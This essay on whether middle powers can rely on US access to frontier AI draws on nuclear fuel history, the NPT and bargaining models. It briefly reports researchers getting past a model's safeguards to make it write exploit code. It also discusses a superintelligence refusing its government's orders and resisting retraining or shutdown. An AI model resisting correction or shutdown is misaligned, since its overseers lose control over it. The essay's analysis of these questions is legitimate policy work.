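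It would still cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while the most likely European and national sources could provide only tens of billions. Brookings suggests using existing government spending, since public bodies in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year. But trade rules limit how far governments can favour their own suppliers, and Washington could respond by restricting access to chips. Brookings accepts that its measures would not close the gap in frontier computing power. They would also take time. Noetra doesn't plan to have its main robotics model until around fiscal year 2030.

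In *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj proposes forming a coalition first and deciding later whether to build anything. Its members would use their joint control of the chip supply chain to bargain for access to American models, and would pay for a frontier project only if that failed. guywj admits that the Dutch company ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chip-printing machines has given Europe almost no leverage so far, because the United States can retaliate over trade, finance or defence. Bargaining first would save a great deal of money if it worked, but if it failed, the delay would have made Leicht's project even more expensive.

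Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers should focus on adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies, where they could compete with anyone. A country that followed this advice could do very well as long as its suppliers kept selling to it. If the suppliers stopped, few of its many skilled AI users would know how to build the technology themselves.

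## Whether promises of access can be trusted

Many countries without nuclear weapons also had to trust foreign suppliers to provide reactor fuel. Article IV of the NPT gave them a claim to nuclear equipment, materials and information, but it set no quantities, prices or delivery dates, and no penalty for a supplier that refused.

### Reactor fuel in the 1970s

In the early 1970s, a typical power reactor needed uranium containing 2 to 3 percent uranium-235, the kind that most reactors run on. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7 percent, so it had to be enriched first, and the United States was the only country that did this for foreigners on a large scale. Its agreements promised them "equitable access". American officials had told Congress and foreign governments that this meant first come, first served, according to a March 1975 report by Congress's auditors, the General Accounting Office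 (GAO).

By 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission had contracts and requests to fuel power stations with a combined capacity of 364,000 megawatts, but its enrichment plants could supply at most 320,000. In June it stopped signing contracts. It made exceptions for Egypt, Israel and Iran because President Nixon had personally promised them fuel.

Another 93 requests were waiting, 78 of them from abroad. Japan had applied early, so under the old rule it would have received 25 of the 27 firm contracts it wanted, while Western Europe would have received one of 33. Officials thought this was unfair, so they took away six of Japan's 25 contracts, even though Japan had followed the rules. They gave five to France, West Germany and Spain. The sixth went to a utility in Puerto Rico, which would otherwise have been the only American applicant without one.

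The commission offered 45 other foreign customers conditional contracts, which would take effect only if American regulators approved the use of recycled plutonium as reactor fuel. On 6 August 1974 Nixon promised to supply these customers regardless of the regulators' decision. He resigned three days later, and in 1977 President Carter put off commercial recycling indefinitely. Utilities then cancelled so many planned reactors that the expected shortage never came, and Nixon's promise was never tested.

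Japan's next dispute with Washington was over a reprocessing plant that Japan had just finished building at Tokai. Japan could process American-supplied fuel there only if both governments agreed that safeguards would work. The Carter administration wanted to discourage reprocessing everywhere, and it considered requiring Japan to run the plant without producing pure plutonium. Prime Minister Takeo Fukuda called the matter one of life and death for Japan. As Costello explains, the 1973 oil embargo had reminded Japanese leaders how much of their energy came from abroad.

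American officials Smith, Holbrooke and Nye (1977) acknowledged in *Options Paper to the President on the Japanese Nuclear Reprocessing Facility* that the strictest option would go far beyond what the agreement intended and could cost Japan up to $400 million. They also expected Japan to call it discriminatory, since Washington was not asking the same of the Europeans. Japan was eventually allowed to process up to 99 tons of fuel in the normal way but had to postpone turning the plutonium into new fuel, according to *Nuclear fuel cycle in Japan*. It had to keep asking for extensions until a new agreement in 1988 gave it advance consent for thirty years.

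Congress changed the terms for everyone with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, *Public Law 95-242* (1978). It promised "a reliable supply of nuclear fuel" to countries with suitable nonproliferation policies, but it also ordered the president to start renegotiating existing agreements immediately. The renegotiation provision is now in the U.S. Code as *Renegotiation of agreements for cooperation*.

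In 1963 the United States agreed to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years. After India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Congress required inspections of all India's nuclear facilities, which India refused. The U.S. Senate let a last disputed shipment through by two votes in 1980, and in 1982 Washington arranged for France to supply the fuel instead. The Americans had a serious reason to change the terms, but they still changed them halfway through the contract.

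Congress also asked for plans for an emergency stockpile, which would provide fuel to countries that followed nonproliferation rules if their normal supply failed. According to the U.S. Code, it was to hold enough fuel to generate 100,000 megawatt-years of electricity, about what a hundred large reactors produce in a year. In 1981 GAO found that the government had not fully implemented the act and that few foreign countries had accepted it. The IAEA opened a fuel bank in Kazakhstan in 2019.

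Buyers had meanwhile found other suppliers. European governments backed two enrichment companies, Eurodif and Urenco. A parliamentary answer in Hansard (1978) confirms that Brazil had a contract with Urenco by that year. Senator Abraham Ribicoff complained in *A Market-Sharing Approach to the World Nuclear Sales Problem* that West Germany and France were selling Brazil and Pakistan the sensitive fuel plants that the United States had long refused to export.

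Overall, American allies got most of what Article IV had promised. Japan, for example, built more than fifty reactors. But the United States repeatedly changed the terms, and its allies coped partly because utilities had to sign fuel contracts eight years before the first delivery, which gave them time to look for other suppliers. Utilities could also store spare fuel, whereas a customer who uses an AI model over the internet has nothing to store.

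### Mythos and Fable, April to July 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access only to eleven named partners, all American, and more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before criminals attacked it.

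Banks and governments elsewhere used much of the same software, but most could not use the model. Britain's AISI was an exception. According to ORF Middle East, a think tank, Germany's central bank publicly asked for European access and India's finance minister called an emergency meeting with regulators. A Singaporean minister warned parliament not to count on early access to every frontier model. The White House blocked Anthropic's proposal to expand the group with access to about 120 organisations, citing national security and a shortage of computing power.

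European finance ministers and the European Central Bank spent weeks demanding access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos, according to The Next Web. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that the company was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. They included ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency and the first EU body to get Mythos, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) had reported the day before. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports that organisations in Japan, India and South Korea were also included.

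President Trump's executive order on AI security, which came out the same day, asked companies to voluntarily show their most capable models to the US government before any other partner. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* points out that the threshold for deciding which models qualify is classified.

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to selected partners. The order to cut off foreign nationals came on 12 June. It made no exception for allies, foreigners living in the United States or Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so Americans lost both models too. The order did not cover Mythos Preview, so ENISA presumably kept its access to that model.

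Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains what had alarmed the government. Researchers at Amazon had got past Fable's safeguards and made it identify several software flaws and, in one case, write code to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same code. Foreign users had therefore lost access to Fable because of something they could still do with a Chinese model.

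Anthropic objected to the order but obeyed it the same day. Brian Egan, a former State Department legal adviser, called the controls "unprecedented" in *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Microsoft had earlier promised European customers that it would challenge in court any government order to suspend its services there, but a lawsuit could easily take longer than the Fable episode did.

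American organisations got Mythos 5 back first. On 26 June the Commerce Department allowed its release to some "trusted partners" (CNA, *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos to 'trusted partners'*, 2026). When the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic was still negotiating over its other partners, including the foreign ones. Fable returned worldwide on 1 July with a stricter filter. The filter blocked the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to future models and a share of its computing power for testing. Bove called the result a "fragile truce" (*Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

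Allied governments had little part in this. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at the G7 summit in France during the suspension, but according to RUSI they did not discuss the order. More than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking Washington to lift the order. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that trust between American and European cyber specialists survived but the episode strengthened the political case for European AI. In Britain, a group of companies including BAE Systems announced plans for what they called the country's first fully sovereign frontier model.

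The suspension may have been short partly because every American customer lost Fable too and had a reason to complain. If AI companies learn to verify nationality, Washington could cut off foreigners alone, and fewer Americans would mind.

### Why access may become scarcer

In *Cut Off*, written before the June order, Leicht gives three reasons to expect less access to the best models. The White House had already cited two of them, security and computing power, when it blocked Anthropic's expansion in the spring.

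Leicht begins with security. A model that finds flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so developers have good reason to start with a few trusted users. Intelligence agencies may also want a delay. If the National Security Agency is using an unknown flaw to spy on someone, it would want to know whether a new model will expose that flaw before everyone repairs it. Developers also want to stop rivals from distilling their models, since they can't easily recover their research costs if a cheap copy appears within six months. Leicht expects developers to check customers' identities more strictly and to offer less by default.

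Because chips are scarce, foreign customers compete with American ones for access. Cheaper computing would not end this competition, because prices fall for what models could already do a year ago, while the newest models have been getting more expensive to run. Leicht suggests that Congress might give American firms first claim on the output of American AI, much as a recent proposal would have given them first claim on American chips.

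Finally, a government that controls access for security reasons can use that control for other purposes. The Trump administration often links unrelated disputes, and Leicht is sure that some American government would eventually use access to AI in this way. He expects a new model to go to American security agencies first, then to trusted American companies and perhaps a few foreign ones, then to customers who pass strict checks. Many others might only ever get it inside a limited product such as a chatbot. By the time everyone had full access, the next model would be going through the same stages.

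AI companies also have strong reasons to maintain access. They need revenue to pay for their chips, and Anthropic's foreign customers are too valuable to give up without good reason. Competition also helps. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that OpenAI decided to give the European Commission access to its own cyber model, so the EU did not depend on Anthropic alone. In October Anthropic began accepting applications from security professionals for three levels of access to its most capable models, which is broader than the April arrangement but still ranks users.

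Chinese models also limit how much Washington can gain from cutting off access. They handled more than 45 percent of the text processed through OpenRouter each week in April 2026, up from under 2 percent in October 2024, according to ORF Middle East. For many uses, they are close enough to the frontier to replace American models. Singapore's national AI programme, for example, builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

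But Chinese supply also has political risks. In April Beijing ordered Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI company that had moved from China to Singapore. ORF Middle East also expects American agencies to pressure countries that rely heavily on Chinese models, as they did with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Chinese intervention and American pressure together could make a country's backup supplier as unreliable as its main one.

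### Making a cut-off expensive

Forethought has a two-stage plan for middle powers, and success at either stage would be enough. First, they keep as much economic and military leverage as they can while AI advances, mainly by securing access to the best models. Then they use that leverage to bind the United States before it becomes too powerful to need them.

Data centres are the most practical part of the first stage. Under the contracts Leicht proposes, allies would supply sites and cheap electricity in return for access. If a company broke its contract, the host could cut the power, leaving the company with an expensive data centre it couldn't use. The company would therefore have reason to lobby against any order from Washington to break the contract.

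This could work well against commercial temptation. Suppose a company has spent $10 billion on a data centre in Hokkaido and could earn an extra $1 billion a year by selling Japan's share of its newest model to Americans. It would keep serving Japan rather than risk losing the data centre. A government order is different, because disobeying it could threaten the whole company. In June Anthropic switched off its best models for every customer rather than defy Washington, so the loss of one foreign data centre would hardly have changed its decision. Lobbying might shorten a ban, but the host would still be without the model until the ban ended. If the host cut the power, it would also lose any older models that the centre was running.

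A data centre abroad may also be subject to American law. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department extended its export controls to some foreign data centres that sell remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Chatham House says that aligning with a superpower does not guarantee access to its best models in a crisis, when a country would need them most.

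The chip supply chain gives allies leverage over Washington. The German Marshall Fund argues that no AI export controls can work without the active participation of countries such as Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Forethought goes further and proposes that they threaten to sell chips and chip-making machines to China instead of the United States. It admits that this is far outside what politicians would now consider.

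Such a threat works too slowly to match a cut-off. Washington can stop access to a model in an afternoon, but American data centres would keep running for years on the chips they already have. Customers can also reduce their dependence on Japan. After Japan tightened controls in 2019 on exports to South Korea of three chemicals used to make chips and screens, Korean companies started finding other suppliers and making more themselves. The threat to supply China is especially hard for Japan to make, because Japan wants American protection largely against China.

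Forethought also suggests that middle powers invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for guaranteed access. Amazon is one of Anthropic's biggest investors, yet its stake did not keep Fable available to its own cloud customers. According to Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, Amazon itself alerted the government. Shareholders can't vote to make a company disobey the law, and an order that cut off foreign customers would probably lower the share price just when foreign investors wanted compensation.

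Iran tried something similar with nuclear fuel. In the 1970s it lent about $1 billion to help build Eurodif's plant in France and took an indirect stake that entitled it to a tenth of the output. After the 1979 revolution the new government stopped its payments, and France later refused to deliver uranium. Iran eventually got its money back but never received the fuel.

Forethought also advises middle powers to adopt frontier AI widely, so that a cut-off would cost American companies more revenue. This advice increases the risk it is meant to reduce, because wide adoption would also make a cut-off more harmful to the country itself.

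### Guarantees for a much stronger America

All these forms of leverage weaken if the United States builds superintelligence and no longer needs foreign chips, money or electricity. In response, Forethought proposes a kill switch that would let allies destroy American data centres, an idea it takes from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Allies would demand this power as a condition of supplying chips. The United States could make the data centres easier to attack by putting them somewhere exposed, such as space.

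A kill switch would work much better against a total cut-off than against the kind that has happened. If Washington delayed a new model for six months, Japan would probably wait rather than destroy hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of its ally's property, and Washington would know that. Destroying the data centres would also end the service Japan wanted back and might start a war. A hacker or a false alarm could set off the switch, and the United States could keep copies of its models at sites its allies didn't know about. An American president would accept such terms only if the United States were very short of chips.

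The second stage of Forethought's plan relies on a superintelligence that refuses to crush other countries. The United States could still use this system to become as rich as it liked. It would give up an option it may not want, and in return other countries would keep trading with it and stop threatening its data centres.

The refusal would bind Americans only if they could not retrain the AI, replace it with a stronger one or send soldiers to shut it down. Forethought compares checking this to predicting who would win a civil war between the AI and the people trying to overrule it. The plan would also work only if developers could make a superintelligence reliably follow any rule, which MIRI's researchers doubt.

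Even a superintelligence that always refused to attack other countries would not guarantee them access to AI. Washington could stop selling AI to Japan without invading anyone, and the superintelligence could allow it. Forethought suggests a stronger version in which the AI also ensures that other countries get equal access. That would protect Japan's economy as well as its borders, but Americans would have to give up control over their most valuable export, a much larger sacrifice than giving up conquest.

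Forethought expects any handover of power to the AI to be gradual, and it wants middle powers to start early because their leverage will shrink. They could first ask Washington to disclose the rules that govern powerful AI systems in the US government and to build military AI that obeys international law. They currently cannot see even the threshold that determines which models the US government examines first.

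## Which bargains China and the middle powers could accept

A country may do well to accept an unreliable promise of access, because if it refuses, it may be just as far behind and have no promise. Most of the losses that Leicht fears come from being junior, and Japan could suffer them without signing anything. The treaty's only added drawbacks are that a signatory gives up its chance of reaching the frontier on its own and may also have to admit inspectors or do without new open-weight models. In return, it may get more dependable access and a lower risk of catastrophe.

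Kenya has almost no chance of building frontier AI in the next decade, so it would lose very little by promising not to. China has a good chance and would lose much more.

### An illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented. They illustrate how two governments could look at the same treaty and reach opposite decisions.

| Outcome | Value | Middle power's odds without a deal | China's odds without a deal |
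|---|---|---|---|
| Parity with the leader | 100 | 5% | 60% |
| Junior status with access | 60 | 60% | 10% |
| Junior status without access | 20 | 35% | 30% |

Without a deal, there is a 20 percent chance of a catastrophe, which is worth 0 to everyone. The odds in the table apply if no catastrophe happens.

Suppose a treaty would make both countries junior for good, cut the risk of catastrophe to 5 percent and make access 85 percent reliable. To either country it would be worth:

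0.95 × (0.85 × 60 + 0.15 × 20) = 51.3

Without the treaty, the middle power can expect 0.8 × (5 + 36 + 7) = 38.4, so it signs. China can expect 0.8 × (60 + 6 + 6) = 57.6, so it refuses.

The middle power would sign even if the treaty did nothing for safety. With the risk of catastrophe at 20 percent either way, better access alone would raise its expected value from 38.4 to 43.2. China would sign only if it put the risk without a deal, *p*, above about 29 percent. Its expected value without a deal, 72 × (1 − *p*), would then fall below the 51.3 it could expect from signing. Nothing Xi has proposed suggests that he thinks the risk is that high.

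Even if access under the treaty were completely reliable, the treaty would be worth 0.95 × 60 = 57 to China, which would still narrowly refuse. The middle power would sign if access were at least about 51 percent reliable. Better guarantees of access are therefore valuable to Japan, but on these numbers they would not be enough to persuade China.

The results depend on the odds that each government believes, and governments can be optimistic about their own programmes. A coalition of middle powers that put its chance of parity above about 34 percent would refuse the treaty too, if its other odds stayed in proportion. The calculation also gives rank no value of its own, though openly accepting second place could hurt Xi politically at home more than the table reflects.

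### The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan

The Soviet Union was about four years behind the United States when it turned down an offer to put the bomb under international control. Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, presented the Baruch Plan on 14 June 1946. According to Gosling's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would have reduced its arsenal in stages, each only after the matching stage of international control was in place. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bomb first. Under Baruch's timetable, it would have had to open its nuclear industry to foreigners while the Americans still had their weapons.

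Baruch also wanted to punish violators without letting any great power veto the punishment. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied in July that undermining the principles of the United Nations in this way would be dangerous and perhaps fatal (Otago Daily Times, *RUSSIA REJECTS PLAN*, 1946).

The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files which suggest that inspection was not the main obstacle. In October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, condemned the plan as a device for keeping the American monopoly, and warned that the other side might acquire atomic bombs too. But a Soviet scientific adviser had just complained that his delegation looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification, and in November Stalin approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection. When the commission voted on 31 December, ten members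 supported Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan was "a dead letter by early 1947", according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

Fairer terms might not have changed the result. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build the bomb, and his scientists tested one in August 1949. Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his. In the terms of the example, Stalin thought his chance of parity was close to 100 percent, so no junior place was worth accepting.

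China is less certain to reach parity in AI, which leaves more room for a deal. But Baruch's timetable would be a bad model. If China had to open its data centres before any limit applied to American companies, Beijing could repeat Molotov's objection. MIRI's draft halt avoids this by limiting both countries' training from the start.

### India's price

India had no nuclear weapons when it refused to sign the NPT, and it refused despite pressure from Canada, which was providing economic aid and nuclear cooperation. In December 1967, Canada's high commissioner warned Prime Minister Indira Gandhi that his parliament would probably demand a review of both if India did not sign. Gandhi answered that Canada and the nuclear powers did not understand her dilemma. According to an American embassy report published by the National Security Archive, she saw no alternative to keeping the nuclear option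 open "with China at her back, and Pakistan lurking on the sidelines".

Some Indian officials might have accepted better terms. Vikram Sarabhai, who ran India's atomic energy commission, opposed building nuclear explosives. In April 1968 he told an American official that he could support the Non-Proliferation Treaty if the superpowers froze their nuclear forces and gave non-nuclear states stronger guarantees against nuclear threats. He also wanted one rule for all countries on nuclear explosives for civil projects such as digging canals, whether it allowed or banned them. The nuclear powers were not willing to go that far. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device, which it described as a peaceful explosion.

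Pakistan said it would not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty unless India did, and Argentina and Chile held back because Brazil would not sign. One country's refusal could likewise lead others to reject an AI bargain. Japan would find it harder to give up frontier AI if South Korea kept its own programme, whatever the United States offered.

Because India refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it had limited access to foreign reactors and fuel for decades. In 2008, with American support, the main nuclear exporters agreed to trade with India even though it had not joined. A large country that refuses an AI bargain might reasonably hope for similar treatment once it became important enough.

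Countries that were willing to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty used the negotiations to improve it. Mexico was the first to suggest a separate article on disarmament, which became Article VI. The United States wanted the treaty to last indefinitely but accepted a term of twenty-five years because Italy and West Germany wanted a time limit.

Italy's foreign minister, Amintore Fanfani, went further and proposed that non-nuclear states renounce the bomb on condition that the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament and protected them against nuclear attack. An American negotiator saw this as a competitor to the NPT, and it came to nothing. An AI treaty could include a similar condition, so that a junior state's promise would lapse if its supplier withheld a model. But the state might need years to rebuild a frontier programme.

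### Trading technology for restraint

The illustrative calculation takes the treaty's terms as given, but a leader also needs a reason to keep its side of the bargain after the others have stopped competing. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) uses game theory to work out when a leader would have such a reason.

The model has two states, one of which starts ahead in AI. In each period, each state decides whether to pay for research, which may produce a discovery and may also cause an accident that harms both states. A discovery earns its owner twice as much while the other state lacks it. At some unknown point, one more discovery will turn out to be "transformative AI". The state that gets there first benefits in every later period, while the other loses.

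The leader and the laggard can race, or they can make a deal in which the laggard stops its research. Each time the leader discovers something new, it hands over an older discovery, so the gap stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery. No court enforces the deal, but if the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes its research, they go back to racing for good.

Whether the deal holds depends on how far behind the laggard is. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, it works only if the laggard is two discoveries behind. A laggard one discovery behind would rather try to win. If the laggard is three or more behind, the leader has too little to fear from a race and would rather keep everything. They call this the Goldilocks effect. Higher stakes can help the deal work. When they made losing the race only a quarter as bad, the deal failed at every gap because the leader had less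 reason to avoid a race.

A large gap between the leader and the laggard doesn't always rule out a deal. If accidents would do enough damage, the leader may keep sharing just to stop the laggard from doing risky research. And if individual discoveries bring little benefit, a laggard that is far behind will give up without being offered anything in return.

On this reasoning, the middle powers most willing to sign a deal are the least able to hold the United States to it. Japan on its own is unlikely to win a race, so Washington would lose little by ending the deal. China is close enough to the frontier to pose a threat, but for that reason it may not want the bargain. A joint middle-power project might therefore give its members leverage even if it never reached the frontier, provided Washington believed that it could.

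Stafford and Trager also tested a deal in which the leader pays the laggard in money. The leader's advantage then grows with every discovery until the laggard is too far behind to race. At that point the leader may have no reason to keep paying, and a laggard that foresees this will not stop its research. Payments work in some cases, including some where sharing technology fails. They are most likely to fail where discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

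Giving a country access to a model over the internet is more like giving it money than sharing knowledge with it. Stafford and Trager mention such access as another way to compensate the side that is behind, but they do not model it. Japanese companies could earn a great deal by using American models while Japan's ability to train its own declined. As it declined, Washington would have less reason to keep the service open. If American companies instead handed over older models with their training methods, Japan would stay a fixed distance behind and could resume the race.

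The NPT offers some support for this account. Stafford and Trager point out that the American and Soviet drafts at first dealt only with stopping the spread of weapons. Several countries that could have built a bomb within a decade then insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and the superpowers added it. The historian Dane Swango disputes that this was a trade, since the United States had not committed to helping every country that signed and was willing to help some that didn't. Sharing the technology may also have backfired, since some of the research Stafford and Trager cite found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons.

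That danger is greater with AI, because commercial and dangerous models are trained with largely the same methods. The model of the deal also leaves out sabotage, war and any third country. Even when the deal works, the leader reaches transformative AI first, and a Chinese government that signed would have to accept this in advance.

### Sharing the benefits

Several proposals try to make restraint attractive through what researchers call benefit sharing, which means promising other countries part of the income from AI. Hatz describes Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", named after and modeled on Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer of civilian nuclear technology. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of AI widely, and together restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to countries that stayed out.

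Benefit sharing could make signing worth more to China than refusing, which reliable access could not do in the illustrative calculation. If the treaty raised the value to China of junior status with access from 60 to 68, signing would be worth 57.8, slightly more than refusing. Washington might achieve that increase by lifting some chip controls or by letting China keep fairly strong models of its own. But each concession would also improve China's chances if it later left the treaty, so Washington would have to trust the treaty's inspectors.

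The form of the benefit matters as much as its size. The United States could stop annual payments with one vote in Congress, and it has shown that it can stop access quickly. It could not easily take back chips already in Osaka or a model that Japanese engineers had copied. Countries without the staff to use chips or models would still need money and services, even though the United States could withdraw those more easily.

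A joint laboratory would go further by giving members a share in frontier AI. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Tolga Bilge for an international laboratory that would develop models above 10²³ operations, and one by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil that sets the threshold at 10²⁴. No member would formally be junior, but the host government could seize the laboratory. Members would also have to do roughly what Baruch asked of Stalin, and give up their own largest projects in exchange for a share of something that might not work.

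### Whether China would sign and cheat

Dodge and Hochberg, who expect China to sign and then cheat, would reject all these bargains. They think inspectors could not prevent the cheating, because the same model can write both legal briefs and phishing campaigns. They want the United States to keep chips, software and expertise from China and its allies as far as it can.

Stafford and Trager's model contains a partial reply. In one version, the laggard can do research in secret and the leader can't check. But the laggard can't make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would reveal them too. It would also be paying for research while the leader gave it older discoveries for free. Depending on the values of the model's variables, the laggard may still gain by cheating, in which case the leader, knowing this, refuses to sign. Otherwise, the deal holds without inspection.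 The laggard is more likely to be honest if transformative AI is a long way off or if accidents are frequent or harmful.

This reply gets weaker as AI improves. If a secret programme needed only one more year to reach transformative AI, the cost of running it would be trivial compared with the benefit. No government can now be confident that transformative AI is decades away, so a treaty with China would still need inspectors.

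Inspection may also be more practical than Dodge and Hochberg allow. They are right that nobody can tell from a data centre's equipment whether its model is writing briefs or phishing emails, but checking a limit on training mainly requires knowing how many chips a country has and what they are being used for. Dodge and Hochberg's own policy requires the US government to track chips around the world without Chinese help. That should be easier for inspectors whom China had agreed to admit. Stafford and Trager add that large-scale cheating would require hiring and buying that others would probably notice.

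The leader can cheat as well. An American company could finish a much better AI model and tell nobody outside the US government. In another version of the theoretical model, the laggard cannot see the leader's discoveries, so the two agree that the leader will hand one over on fixed dates. This can work, but the laggard has to accept some uncertainty about how far behind it is. Japan would face that uncertainty under almost any bargain.

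### The diplomacy of 2026

The United States and China have so far agreed on steps that don't change their relative positions. During Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House called the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", but President Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean the talks are about machines far more capable than people. The Chinese government's statement, quoted with the American one in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers only to "AI".

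On 11 November the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the next talks, in Shenzhen, would cover methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Six days later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

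Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for the two countries to deal with AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control, while Trump opposed global rules that might hold it back (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). They did not settle their disputes over AI chips and export controls (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026). CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists new American curbs on AI chips among the threats to better relations.

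Modest agreements like these suit China well. If they cut the risk of catastrophe in the illustrative calculation from 20 to 19 percent, China's expected value would rise from 57.6 to 58.3, compared with 51.3 under a treaty that made it junior. The middle power's expected value would rise only from 38.4 to 38.9. Beijing and Washington could therefore agree on many such measures, which would help each of them a little and leave Japan as dependent as before.

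Middle powers have meanwhile had to decide whose organisations to join. China launched its World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026 with 29 founding members. Pax Silica, the American supply-chain initiative, has 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the European Union. The EU joined in June, after France had at first objected. Kazakhstan has joined both organisations. Both could affect what a middle power would get from an NPT-style bargain, though neither is such a bargain itself.

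The State Department's draft letter against "duplicative initiatives" would make joining both much harder. Brookings notes that the draft never names China. Its wording is broad enough to cover a group of middle powers training models together without Beijing's involvement. If Washington enforced it, a country could give up its best alternative to American AI just by joining a supply-chain agreement. Washington could then offer worse terms in a later treaty, and the country would still be better off signing.

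Britain has proposed an AI agreement that would not divide countries into senior and junior members. Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for this "Manchester Compact" on 30 November and hopes to agree it during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails". People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should serve purposes such as science and medicine and stay out of the hands of "bad actors". Britain's AISI will propose international standards and offer other countries its expertise. The government has put the compact ahead of a British AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*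 (2026).

China could accept most of these principles without accepting second place, since they would apply to everyone and none of them caps how capable AI may become. Their wording is also close to what Xi asked for in Shenzhen. The United States may be harder to persuade, given what Trump said there about global rules. Japan would have little reason to refuse, since it would learn more about the models it buys, though no supplier would have to keep selling them.
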